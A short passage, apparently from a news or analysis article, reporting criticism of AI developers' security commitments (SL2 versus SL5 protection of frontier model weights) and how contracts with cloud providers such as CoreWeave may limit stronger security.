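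Developers' commitments about their own security also suggest how much they are likely to ask of cloud providers, since a developer that aims only for SL2 itself has little reason to pay a provider for SL5. Nevo criticizes Google DeepMind for planning, in version 2.0 of its safety framework, only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. By Nevo's reading, OpenAI's second framework did not commit the company to any specific security measures for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

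There are signs that the industry is aiming for stronger security. The security chiefs of OpenAI and the cloud company Fluidstack contributed to the SL5 draft, as did Anthropic's deputy security chief, though being listed as contributors does not mean they endorse it. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, reports that the SL5 team is now building mock data centers in coordination with frontier developers. Contracts signed today may limit how far a developer can act on the results. OpenAI, for example, would have to pay CoreWeave extra for stricter security, and even then CoreWeave might have to rebuild parts of a finished data center to shield it against electronic eavesdropping.
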